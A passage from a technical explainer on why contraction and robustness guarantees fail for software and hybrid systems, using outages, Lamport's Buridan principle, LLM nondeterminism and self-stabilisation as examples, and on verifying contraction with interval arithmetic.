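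A one-sided model also needs a grid, so it doesn't avoid the growth in the number of states. The vehicle has only three variables but needs about 80,000 states. Zamani and colleagues say size is the main limitation of their method.

Verifiers can avoid a fixed grid of states by calculating, at each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. *Closing the Loop* (2026) does this for systems that a neural network controls. Its tool, CLIPPER, can handle all 12 problems in a standard benchmark, where the controller must reach a target and avoid unsafe states. However, the analysis replaces each continuous system with one that moves in discrete steps, using the rate of change at the start of each step. The same rule made the simulated spring's swings grow in an earlier example. A proof about the continuous system would therefore have to include in b the error that stepping introduces.

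### Which properties carry over

The real system is guaranteed to stay out of a region if the symbolic model stays out of that region enlarged by the tolerance on every side. It is guaranteed to reach a target if the symbolic model reaches that target shrunk by the tolerance. The same adjustments work for combined tasks, such as visiting one place and then another without entering a third.

These guarantees apply only at the end of each step, so the real system could enter the unsafe set and leave again between steps. A larger safety margin can rule this out if the state's speed is bounded. If the state moves by at most 0.5 units per second and each step lasts 1 second, the state is never more than 0.25 units from its position at the nearest step end. Adding the tolerance of 0.158 gives a required margin of 0.408.

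The exact timing of events in the model does not carry over to the real system. If the model's value rises past a threshold at 0.01 units per second, an error of 0.158 can shift the crossing by about 16 seconds. If the model's value peaks only 0.1 above the threshold, the real value may never reach the threshold.

Two variables that are always equal in the model may differ by up to 0.316 in the real system, since each can be off by 0.158 in opposite directions. If the model moves exactly along the edge of the unsafe set, its margin is zero, so the real system could be on either side of the edge or cross it repeatedly.

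Software that acts on a threshold can give the model and the real system different inputs. Suppose a program turns on a heater below 60 °C. If the model is at 60.1 °C and the real tank is at 59.95 °C, the program heats the tank but not the model. A bound that assumes identical inputs then no longer applies.

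## Why do contraction arguments fail in software and other discrete systems?

The heater program in the last example would treat the model and the tank differently if their temperatures were on opposite sides of 60 °C, even if they were a billionth of a degree apart. Small-gain arguments need a limit on how much each part can amplify a difference, and this program has none. Such thresholds are common in software, and they are one of five reasons why methods for continuous systems often fail there.

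### Branches

A *branch* is a point where a program does one thing if a condition holds and something else if it doesn't. Take a program that updates a number x at each step:

next x = 0.5·x, if x is below 1

next x = 0.5·x + 10, if x is 1 or more

Either rule on its own halves every difference. But two copies that start at 0.999999 and 1.000001 are about 10 apart after one step, and they eventually approach 0 and 20.

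The earlier system with rate of change x − x³ can also send two nearly identical copies to different resting states, but only over time. Its Jacobian never exceeds 1, so in 10 units of time a difference grows by a factor of at most about 22,000. From this bound, we can calculate how close the copies must start to stay within a given distance for that long. With the branch, copies on opposite sides of 1 don't stay close, however small their initial difference.

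*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) uses this property to explain why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A system described by continuous functions, Parnas wrote, can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause small changes in its outputs. Older discrete devices had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has far more states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has a huge number of states and little repetition.

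Parnas overestimated how predictable continuous systems are, since chaotic systems are continuous and can still behave unexpectedly. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) object that he overstated how discontinuous software is, because some programs are continuous despite their branches. They agree that branches are the most basic source of discontinuity and that complete software systems are rarely continuous.

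Sometimes the task itself is discontinuous, so every correct program for it must be discontinuous too. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the only item costs 10 and is worth 1,000. If its price rises by a millionth, the best achievable value drops from 1,000 to zero.

Discontinuity also weakens the evidence from tests. If a continuous part has a gain of at most 5 and engineers test it at inputs 0.1 apart, every untested input between them is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its output is within 0.25 of a tested output. When a program has branches, testing it at one input may tell engineers nothing about its output at the next.

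### Two outages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version from February 2024 introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed data to these rules supplied only 20 values.

This had no effect for months, because the rules that CrowdStrike used in its tests, and the first ones it sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific match in that field. When the software tried to look up the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed. A separate program had checked the new rules before release, but it was also written on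 the assumption that there would be 21 values.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. A single criterion in one field of one rule triggered it. CrowdStrike's 12 automated tests for this type of rule all used a wildcard in that field, so more tests like these would not have revealed the fault.

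The other outage came from a file that was too long. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to classify each request as coming from a person or a bot. The model reads a regularly updated file listing its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses as inputs. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The new file had more than 200, and the software had no way to handle the error except to stop.

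Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped flowing. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, the main fix came at 14:30, and everything was working again at 17:06. For part of that time the network kept failing and recovering, because it received a new file every five minutes that was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

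An older version of the same software returned no errors on the bad file, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could also turn away people.

The file that triggered Cloudflare's outage had more than tripled in length, so the change was not small by every measure. But the extra rows only repeated existing information, and the damage didn't grow in proportion to their number. The software would have handled 200 rows without failing but stopped at 201. Running the software on many machines didn't help in either outage, because random errors across machines partly cancel but these machines all had the same fault.

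### Contraction erases memory

Even in a program without troublesome branches, two different states can't be arbitrarily close, the way they can in a continuous system. The *Hamming distance* between two strings of bits is the number of positions in which they differ, so two different states are always at least 1 apart.

Suppose a program has 32 bits of memory, and each step at least halves the Hamming distance between any two states that receive the same input. Two copies given the same inputs start at most 32 bits apart, and after five steps they differ in at most one bit. The sixth step makes them identical, because the distance must be a whole number and can be at most one half. From then on, the program's state depends only on the last six inputs, whichever of the 4.3 billion possible states it started in.

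A larger memory hardly delays this. With a billion bytes, or 8 billion bits, halving the distance at each step erases the starting state in 33 steps. Even if each step only has to reduce the distance by at least 1%, the distance is a whole number, so it falls by at least 1 each time and the 32-bit program loses all trace of its starting state within 32 steps.

In a contracting system such as a water tank, the effect of the starting temperature also fades, but it never disappears completely. A difference of 1 degree shrinks to a thousandth of a degree and then to a millionth, and in principle a good enough thermometer could still detect it.

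Choosing another measure of distance doesn't avoid the problem. Under any measure, a program with finitely many states has a smallest non-zero distance between states. If distances keep shrinking by a fixed factor, even if they grow at first, they must eventually fall below that minimum and so reach zero.

The converse is also true for a program without inputs. Suppose all its copies coincide after some number of steps, whatever their starting states. Define the distance between two different states as 2ᵏ, where k is the number of steps until they coincide. Each step reduces k by 1, so it halves this distance until the copies are identical. A program without inputs therefore contracts in some measure of distance exactly when it erases its starting state within a fixed number of steps. *Distributed Consensus on Set-valued Information* (2011) treats the two as equivalent.

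Like the light switch described earlier, a program that has to keep a bank balance or a password until someone changes it needs more than one resting state under the same input, so it cannot contract over its whole state.

Requiring only that the Hamming distance never increases, as in a weakly contracting system, would allow storage but is still very restrictive. *Local negative circuits and fixed points in Boolean networks* (Richard, 2009) shows that this requirement holds only if flipping any one bit, in any state, changes at most one bit of the next state. A program that copies a bit to two places violates this condition.

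### Dependencies without loops

François Robert proved that if the dependencies between the bits in a system of n bits form no loop, the system reaches the same final state from every starting state in at most n steps. Here, one bit depends on another if its next value depends on the other's current value. *Period Piece* (2026) uses a generalisation of this theorem to study a single loop within a larger network. The theorem also covers variables with more than two values, and *Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices* (2023) calls it the seminal result on such networks.

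The proof follows the arrows. Take three bits:

next a = 1

next b = NOT a

next c = a AND b

The bit a depends on nothing, so it is 1 from the first step on. Therefore b is 0 from the second step on, and c is 0 from the third. Every starting state leads to 100 (a = 1, b = 0, c = 0).

Differences can still grow before they disappear. The states 010 and 110 differ in one bit. After one step they become 110 and 101, which differ in two bits, and after three steps both are 100.

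A program that remembers its starting state for longer than n steps must therefore contain a loop. The simplest loop is a bit whose next value equals its current value. But a loop doesn't guarantee memory. With the rules "next a = a AND b" and "next b = 0", a depends on itself, yet both bits are 0 after two steps, whatever their starting values.

Fagiolini and Bicchi (2011), in *Logical Consensus for Distributed and Robust Intrusion Detection*, state Robert's condition in a form that resembles the small-gain test for networks. They write the arrows as a matrix of zeros and ones and apply the rules of logic, in which 1 + 1 = 1. The matrix's spectral radius is then either 0 or 1, and it is 0 exactly when there are no loops. In a continuous network, a loop that shrinks a difference to 0.9 of its size is harmless. A difference in a bit can't shrink to 0.9 of a bit, so any loop makes the spectral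 radius 1 and the test fails.

Fagiolini and Bicchi also give a three-bit system with loops and two resting states, 010 and 111. If an error flips any one bit of 010, the system returns to 010 within two steps. But if an error flips the first or last bit of 111, the system moves to 010 and stays there.

### Finding a useful distance

All these results measure a difference by the number of bits that differ, which often has little to do with how much the difference matters. In the usual binary code, flipping the last bit of a 32-bit whole number changes it by 1, while flipping the first changes it by more than 2 billion. The numbers 7 and 8 differ by only 1, but their four-bit codes, 0111 and 1000, differ in every position.

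Text has the same problem. Changing ">" to "<" in "open the valve if pressure > 5" reverses the command. Replacing "shut the valve" with "close the valve" changes several characters but not the meaning. Any bound on the number of changed characters that allows the second edit also allows the first.

Chaudhuri and colleagues assign a distance to each type of data. The distance between two lists of the same length is the largest difference between matching entries, but lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart. This matters for a program that finds the shortest route through a road network. If a road becomes slightly longer, the length of the best route changes only slightly, but the route itself may switch to one with more junctions. The old and new lists of junctions are then infinitely far apart. Whether the program amplifies small differences therefore depends on whether the output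 of interest is the route or its length.

They also note that every program is trivially continuous in its whole-number inputs, because continuity concerns arbitrarily small changes and a whole number can't change by less than 1. A limit on the gain is still meaningful for such inputs, but it requires a distance that reflects the differences that matter.

One option is to have the designer assign a cost to each disturbance and each kind of behaviour, with zero for normal operation, as in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2013). Any guarantee then depends on those choices. If the designer gives a reversed command a low cost because only one character changed, the guarantee will allow it.

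Another option is to define two states as close if the program behaves similarly from then on, as the distance 2ᵏ above does. But calculating such a distance requires knowing what the program will do from every state, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

### Jumps at different moments

Many systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In these *hybrid systems*, two trajectories can be close almost all the time and still be far apart at certain moments. Biemond, Heemels and colleagues (2015), in *Distance function design and Lyapunov techniques for the stability of hybrid*, trajectories, use a bouncing ball as their example:

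rate of change of height = velocity

rate of change of velocity = −9.81

When the ball hits the floor, its velocity changes sign and keeps its size.

Two balls are thrown straight up from the floor, one at 10 metres per second and the other at 10.01. The slower one lands and bounces after about 2.04 seconds, 2 milliseconds before the other lands. During those 2 milliseconds, one ball is moving up and the other down, each at about 10 metres per second, so their velocities differ by about 20. Making the starting speeds closer shortens this period but doesn't reduce the difference in velocity. If the starting speeds differ by only 0.0001, the period lasts 0.02 milliseconds, but the velocities still differ by about 20.

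Biemond and colleagues call this *peaking*. They simulated a ball that started at 3 metres per second and used a controller to make it follow another that started at 10 metres per second. The two motions converged, and the times at which the two balls bounced grew closer. But the ordinary distance between their states never converged to zero, because it rose again at every bounce.

One solution is a distance that counts two states as identical if a jump turns one into the other. A ball that hits the floor at 10 metres per second is then at distance zero from one that leaves the floor at 10 metres per second, and the peak disappears. This measure is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because going from one state to another through a third can be shorter than going directly.

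The safety specification determines whether the peak matters. The heights of the first two balls differ by only about 2 centimetres while their velocities differ, so a limit on height would need little extra margin. But a controller that pushes in proportion to the velocity difference would push very hard at every bounce.

The repaired distance also doesn't help if only one of the trajectories jumps. This kind of branch happens in the physical world too. A tennis ball that just clears the net and one that just clips it may have been a millimetre apart, but they can land on opposite sides of the court.

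### Decisions with a deadline

A computer carries out a program's branches using continuously varying voltages, even though the branches look like perfect jumps in the code. Describing a wire as 0 or 1 is a coarse model that leaves out the values in between. This is usually harmless because the computer reads a wire only after its voltage has settled, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed why it can't always be harmless.

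Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, starts from an old puzzle about a donkey that stands between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1 and the donkey starts at x. Assuming the donkey obeys ordinary physical laws, its position after time t depends continuously on x. If it starts at 0 it stays at 0, and if it starts at 1 it stays at 1. A continuous function that takes the values 0 and 1 must also take every value in between. So however large t is, there is a range of starting points from which the donkey has not reached either bale by time t.

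By the same argument, no device that must turn a continuous input into one of several discrete answers can guarantee an answer by a fixed deadline. Lamport gives the human example of a driver at a railway crossing without a gate, who must decide whether to cross before the train comes. A driver who arrives early enough crosses and one who arrives late waits, but for some range of arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train arrives.

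Telling an undecided driver to stop doesn't solve the problem, because the driver then has to decide whether they are undecided, and the argument applies to that decision too. Lamport argues that random vibrations don't solve it either. They would upset any perfect balance, which makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but if the starting point is random, they are as likely to push the donkey into indecision as out of it.

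Computers face this problem when they receive a signal from a device that doesn't share their clock. The computer may check the signal while it is changing and read 2.5 volts, halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1. Some circuits may then treat the signal as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport thinks that some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason, before designers recognised the problem.

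The solution is to give the circuit a little time to decide. The earlier system with rate of change x − x³ can serve as a simple model of this circuit, with the resting states −1 and 1 as the two answers. Near zero, x grows like eᵗ, so the circuit is still within 0.1 of zero after time t only if it started within about 0.1·e⁻ᵗ of zero. If every starting point between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that the circuit is still this close to zero is about 5 in a million after 10 units of time and 2 in 10 billion after 20.

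The circuit decides quickly because small differences grow. A contracting circuit with constant input would be useless here, because it has only one resting state and so could give only one answer.

A safety proof can therefore include a very small probability that a decision comes too late, but it can't set that probability to zero. Sometimes a designer can remove the deadline instead. In another of Lamport's examples, a driver heads for a tree and has to pass it on the left or the right. If the car slows down smoothly as it gets closer to a direct hit, it always stops in time, though the driver may take a long time to choose a side.

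The argument assumes that physical systems are continuous, which Lamport could not derive from quantum mechanics. He examined one quantum device that seemed to be an exception and concluded that it was not.

### Language models without randomness

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. Usually a program then picks one at random, favoring high scores, but users can set it to always pick the highest-scoring token. The same question should then always get the same answer.

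Large language models often give different answers to the same request, even with the randomness off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the randomness off. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

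The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which processors finish their work, which many people had blamed, plays no part when language models generate text.

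Choosing the highest-scoring token is a branch in a language model's computation, so when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one is chosen. The chosen token becomes part of the model's input at every later step, so the difference stays in the text and can lead to further differences.

The 80 answers don't necessarily have 80 different meanings. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the birthplace are true, and the number of differing tokens is a poor measure of how much the answers disagree. The differences in wording would matter more if another program acted on the exact text.

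When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the server slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published later the same month, reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in another widely used program for running language models. It also let users fix the starting point of the random numbers, which made answers repeatable even with randomness on.

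Identical arithmetic removes one source of small differences, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to others. Changing a comma in the request can still alter which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs.

Rounding differences can also affect training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates answers and then learns from the scores they receive. Often one program generates the answers and another does the learning, and the two round numbers slightly differently. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this difference, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, and also when the lab used a statistical correction that left the rounding differences in place.

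## What can be guaranteed for discrete systems instead?

A contracting program loses all information about its starting state, but most software has to retain something. Computer scientists and engineers therefore use weaker guarantees, which limit how much a program amplifies a difference or how long the effects of a fault last.

### Programs that don't amplify small changes

If a program runs once and stops, it may be enough that a small change in its input causes at most a proportional change in its output. Suppose the list 3, 8, 5 becomes 4, 7, 6, so that each number changes by 1. The sorted lists are 3, 5, 8 and 4, 6, 7, and their matching entries also differ by 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that sorting has a gain of 1, meaning that it never amplifies a change in the entries of a list, although every standard sorting program contains branches.

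The length of the shortest route through a road network has a larger gain. If the length of each of N roads changes by at most e, the length of the shortest route changes by at most N × e. With 50 roads and errors of up to 10 metres, this limit is 500 metres. As the previous section noted, there is no such limit on how much the route itself can change.

To prove that a branch is harmless, Chaudhuri and colleagues check that both sides give the same result wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. For example:

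next x = x/2, if x is above 2

next x = −5x + 11, otherwise

The condition can flip only at x = 2, where both rules give 1, so the program is continuous. Its gain is 5, the steeper of the two slopes. The branching program in the previous section is discontinuous because its two rules give 0.5 and 10.5 at x = 1.

Loops are harder to prove continuous. In Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, two junctions can be equally far from the start, so a tiny change in the input can decide which one the program handles first. The intermediate results may then differ a lot, but they agree again once the program has handled both. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore treat all the tied steps as one. Their tool proved continuity for 11 of 13 standard algorithms and found the best possible gain for 9 of those. For one shortest-path algorithm, the gain it proved was exponential in the cube of the input's size,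 which is useless in practice.

These proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding errors. They also guarantee little about a program that runs repeatedly on its own output, since a gain of 5 per run allows a difference to grow by a factor of almost ten million in ten runs.

Files and text need a different measure of change. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) limits how much a chosen property of the output can change when a chosen property of the input changes. Its example is a simple malware detector that counts the letter "a", which stands for a malicious pattern, and reports only whether the count is 0–9, 10–19 and so on. The input property is how often each byte occurs, regardless of order. Reordering the file therefore doesn't change the result, and inserting, deleting or replacing one byte changes the count by at most 1, which moves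 the top of the reported range by at most 10.

The detector still has a threshold between 9 and 10, where one edit changes the range by the full 10. But two different files must differ by at least one edit, so the gain is 10 rather than infinite.

The choice of property matters. File length, for example, would not work, because a file of ten a's and a file of ten b's have the same length but very different letter counts. When one program feeds another, their gains multiply only if the property measured on the first program's output limits the property that matters to the second. The proof rules of Campion and colleagues can also give an infinite gain for a loop, which guarantees nothing.

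### Recovering from any state

Programs that run continuously need a guarantee about what happens after a fault. In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra proposed *self-stabilisation*, which requires a system to return to correct behaviour in finitely many steps, whatever state it starts in.

One of his examples is a ring of machines that take turns using something only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. Suppose there are three machines, A, B and C, each with a counter that can be 0, 1 or 2:

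- A may move if its counter equals C's. It then adds 1 to its counter, going from 2 back to 0.
- B may move if its counter differs from A's. It then copies A's.
- C may move if its counter differs from B's. It then copies B's.

Only one machine moves at a time. A machine that may move holds a *token*, which lets it use the printer. If the counters start at 000, only A holds a token, and its move changes them to 100. Then only B can move, giving 110, and then only C, giving 111. After that it is A's turn again.

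Now suppose a fault changes the counters to 020. All three machines hold a token. If A moves first, the counters become 120, and B and C still hold tokens. If B moves next, the counters become 110, and if C moves next, they become 122. Either way, only one token remains. Checking all 27 states shows that the ring returns to one token within two moves, whichever machines move, and then keeps exactly one.

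The ring does not contract, since two copies that start at 000 and 100 can run forever with their tokens at different machines. Self-stabilisation returns a system to a set of acceptable states but does not determine which one, so the system can still have a memory, though a fault may change its contents.

Self-stabilisation doesn't limit the harm during recovery. Several machines may use the printer at once for a move or two, so the ring can't meet a specification that forbids this. Dijkstra's guarantee also assumes that the fault changes only the counters, so it doesn't cover faults in the rules, such as the programming errors behind the two outages.

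### Putting a cost on disturbances

Rungger and Tabuada treat self-stabilisation as a special case of *input-output dynamical stability*. This is the approach mentioned earlier, in which the designer assigns costs to disturbances and behaviours instead of measuring a distance between states. Let I(s) be the cost of the disturbance at step s and O(t) the cost of the system's behaviour at step t. The system must satisfy

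O(t) ≤ the largest value of μ(γ(I(s)), t − s) over all steps s up to t

The function γ maps the cost of a disturbance to the largest behaviour cost it may cause. The function μ gives the part of that behaviour cost that may remain after t − s steps. It falls to zero over time, so the permitted cost after an isolated disturbance does too. If every disturbance has cost at most c, the behaviour cost never exceeds γ(c). A weaker version adds a constant to the right-hand side, for systems that never return exactly to normal.

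In the ring, a fault that scrambles the counters counts as 1, and so does each extra token. If γ(1) = 4 and μ halves the remaining amount at each step, the limit after a fault is 2 at the next step, then 1, then 0.5. The ring satisfies the inequality because it has at most two extra tokens, then at most one, then none. Because token counts are whole numbers, a limit of 0.5 means full recovery.

Rungger and Tabuada report that, for a system with finitely many states, a computer can check this property in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. If a controller that enforces the property exists, a computer can also construct one in polynomial time.

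### Adding up the differences

Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh (2006), in *Input/Output Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets*, study systems whose inputs and outputs come from finite sets of symbols. They call such a system incrementally stable if, for any two runs,

total output difference ≤ γ × total input difference + a constant

at every time. The constant may depend on the two runs but not on the time. If both runs receive the same inputs, their total output difference is finite. Two different symbols can't be arbitrarily close, so the outputs must eventually agree exactly and stay the same. This suits a system that should forget its past, but a program that reports a stored bank balance can't have this property.

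Rounding can destroy it even in a contracting system. Tarraf and colleagues consider the system

next x = 0.5·x + u

with an output that rounds x to a multiple of 4. Let u always be 1. A copy that starts at 0 rises towards 2, and one that starts at 4 falls towards 2. The difference between them halves at every step. But 2 is exactly where the rounding changes, so the first copy outputs 0 forever and the second outputs 4 forever.

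Tarraf and colleagues also prove small-gain theorems for loops of such systems. The incremental version requires both parts to have a gain of at most 1. It also requires any difference in a signal passed between the parts to be at least as large under the output distance of the part it leaves as under the input distance of the part it enters.

The theorem for ordinary gains can apply even when the behaviour of one part is mostly unknown. Suppose data packets arrive at a server in an unknown pattern, but never more than 10n + 50 in any n steps. The gain round the loop is 10 divided by the number of packets the server handles per step, and it must be at most 1. If the server handles 10 per step and the queue starts empty, the queue never exceeds 50. This result limits the queue's length but not the difference between two runs.

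*A Framework for Robust Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets* (2008) gives an efficient algorithm for checking these properties in finite-state machines. The algorithm can compare two runs using a network in which each point is a pair of states and each arrow is a step that both runs take. Each arrow has the value γ × input difference − output difference. If the values around some cycle add up to less than zero, the total eventually falls below every bound as two runs repeat the cycle. If there is no such cycle, the machine is incrementally stable with gain γ.

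### Erasing small errors

Digital circuits remove small errors without losing the information they store. Suppose a logic gate reads any voltage below 2 as a 0 and any voltage above 3 as a 1, and then outputs about 0 or 5 volts. If each wire in a chain of 1,000 gates adds an error of a millivolt, the next gate removes it. In a chain of 1,000 analogue amplifiers with a gain of 1, the same errors could add up to a volt.

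An error of 4 volts, however, turns a 0 into a 1, and every later gate passes on the wrong value at full strength. Gates protect against errors below the threshold better than contraction does, because the difference disappears completely, but they don't protect against errors above it.

Error-correcting codes do the same for whole bits. The simplest one stores three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote, which corrects one wrong copy but not two. If each copy flips with probability 0.001 per hour, independently of the others, the probability that two or more flip in a given hour is about 3 in a million. If a vote every hour also resets any copy that disagrees with the majority, the stored bit has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong after 1,000 hours. If the only vote comes at the end, the chance is about 40%, because errors accumulate. These figures don't hold if one fault can flip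 all three copies at once.

*Convolutional codes* protect continuous streams of data. Tarraf and colleagues explain that with a badly designed encoder, two transmissions that differ in finitely many places can stand for data that differ in infinitely many, so a few transmission errors could cause endless errors in the recovered data. Engineers call such an encoder catastrophic. An encoder can't be catastrophic if the step that turns transmissions back into data is incrementally stable.

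### Contraction of probabilities

Two states of a program can't be arbitrarily close, but two probabilities can. For example, a server might have a 0.9 probability of being up in an hour if it is up now, and a 0.5 probability if it is down now.

If one copy starts up and another starts down, their probabilities of being up differ by 1 at first, 0.4 after an hour, 0.16 after two hours and 0.064 after three. Both probabilities approach 5/6.

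The factor 0.4 is *Dobrushin's coefficient*, named after the mathematician Roland Dobrushin. To calculate it for a random process with any number of states:

1. Pick two states and find the probabilities of each possible next state from both.
2. Find the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event.
3. Repeat this for every pair of states and take the largest result.

Each step multiplies the distance between two probability distributions, measured in the same way, by at most this coefficient. If the coefficient is below 1, the earlier reasoning about mismatch applies. For example, if the coefficient is 0.4 and the model's probabilities for the next hour are wrong by up to 0.01, its long-run probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.017.

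This does not make individual runs converge. Two servers that fail and recover independently are in different states about 28% of the time, however long they run. The coefficient is also of little use for a program without randomness, where it is 0 if every state leads to the same next state and 1 otherwise.

### Systems that flow and jump

Systems that combine continuous motion with jumps can sometimes keep a form of incremental stability. If a shared clock makes two copies of the system jump at the same moments, ordinary distance may be enough to measure the difference between them. Suppose this difference shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second between jumps, and each jump at most triples it. The difference then shrinks overall if successive jumps are always at least 2.2 seconds apart, since ln(3)/0.5 is just under 2.2.

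When the copies jump at different moments, the proof can use a distance adapted to the jumps. For a bouncing ball, such a distance treats the states just before and just after a bounce as identical. If this distance stays small, the real ball stays close to its predicted state, except that its velocity may have the opposite sign near a bounce. Since a bounce changes the ball's direction but not its speed, a limit on the predicted speed also applies to the real ball, with a small margin added. A rule about the ball's direction is not guaranteed to hold near a bounce, even if the prediction satisfies it.

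*Input-to-state stability of interconnected hybrid systems* (Dashkovskiy and Kosmykov, 2010) extends the small-gain theorem to networks of hybrid systems. The theorem guarantees ordinary input-to-state stability (ISS), not incremental ISS, and it requires all the parts to jump at the same time. Otherwise, one part could keep jumping without any time passing, while another stayed fixed far from equilibrium.

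### Large programs and AI agents

Most of these guarantees work best for small components. Complete software systems are rarely continuous, so Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest finding the modules that are and analysing those with continuous methods. Ordinary program verification would still have to cover the rest.

Polynomial-time checks are fast only relative to the number of states, which doubles with every bit of memory. A program with 32 bits has about 4.3 billion states and 18 billion billion pairs of states. A compact description of the system doesn't necessarily help. *Lipschitz robustness of timed I/O systems* (2016) examines the problem of deciding whether the gain of a circuit without a shared clock stays below a given limit. Under one natural measure of timing differences, this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with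 a polynomial amount of memory.

These guarantees are harder to apply to an AI agent that uses a language model to choose its actions. Defining a gain for its text would require a distance between texts that reflects their meaning, and assigning a penalty to each behaviour would require someone to judge in advance how bad it is. Self-stabilisation doesn't help if the agent has already sent an irreversible payment.

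It is easier to limit what the agent can affect. The queue calculation assumed only a limit on the total packet arrivals, and a proof can treat an agent the same way. Suppose every payment has to go through a small separate program that blocks any transfers beyond a total of $1,000 a day. Over 30 days, the agent can transfer at most $30,000, however sensitive its choices are to the wording of a request. The proof then has to cover only the small program and the claim that the agent can't get round it. But the limit applies only to payments, so it wouldn't stop the agent from revealing a password.

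## How can contraction be verified, and how much of the real system does the proof cover?

For continuous systems, most of the earlier bounds rely on a contraction rate that holds at every state in some region. Testing individual states can't prove this, because the condition could fail at an untested state between two that pass. Engineers therefore bound the Jacobian over a whole region, search for a metric by convex optimisation, or train a neural network to supply a metric and then check it.

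### Bounding the Jacobian with intervals

*Interval arithmetic* calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 3 and 5, then a + b is between 4 and 7. The same rules, applied to the formula for a Jacobian, give a range that contains every value the Jacobian takes in the region. Take the system

rate of change of x = x³/3 − x² + u

where u is a constant input. Its Jacobian is x² − 2x. Suppose x is between 0.5 and 1.

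1. x² is between 0.25 and 1.
2. 2x is between 1 and 2.
3. x² − 2x is therefore between 0.25 − 2 = −1.75 and 1 − 1 = 0.

The upper end is 0, so this doesn't prove contraction at any rate. The true range is −1 to −0.75. Step 3 overestimates the upper end because it combines the largest x², which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest 2x, which occurs at x = 0.5. Engineers call this the *dependency problem*.

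One remedy is to rewrite the formula as (x − 1)² − 1, where x appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. The other is to split the region. For x between 0.5 and 0.75 the same three steps give an upper end of −0.4375, and for x between 0.75 and 1 they give −0.5, which proves contraction at a rate of 0.4375. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) uses splitting for systems with neural network controllers. A proven rate below the true one gives a looser bound on the deviation. With a mismatch of up to 0.1, the bound is 0.23 at the proven rate of 0.4375, compared with 0.13 at the true rate of 0.75.

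With n variables, each entry of the Jacobian has its own range, and the verifier needs the fastest growth rate over all matrices within those ranges. The worst case always has every entry at one end of its range, but there are 2^(n²) such matrices. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a theorem that reduces the number to 2ⁿ, because the worst choice for each entry depends only on the signs of the difference's components. For ten variables, that is 1,024 matrices instead of more than 10³⁰, but for 30 variables it is still about a billion.

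Verifying contraction takes less computation in the maximum norm. Its logarithmic norm is the largest row total, so the verifier can take the worst value of each entry and add up n rows. But this works only if the system contracts in a weighted maximum norm, and some systems contract only in other metrics.

A contraction proof usually compares every pair of states, but bounding the deviation only requires comparing the unknown real state with the known predicted one. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) uses this to narrow the ranges. It moves from the predicted state to the real one by changing one variable at a time, keeping the variables not yet changed at their predicted values.

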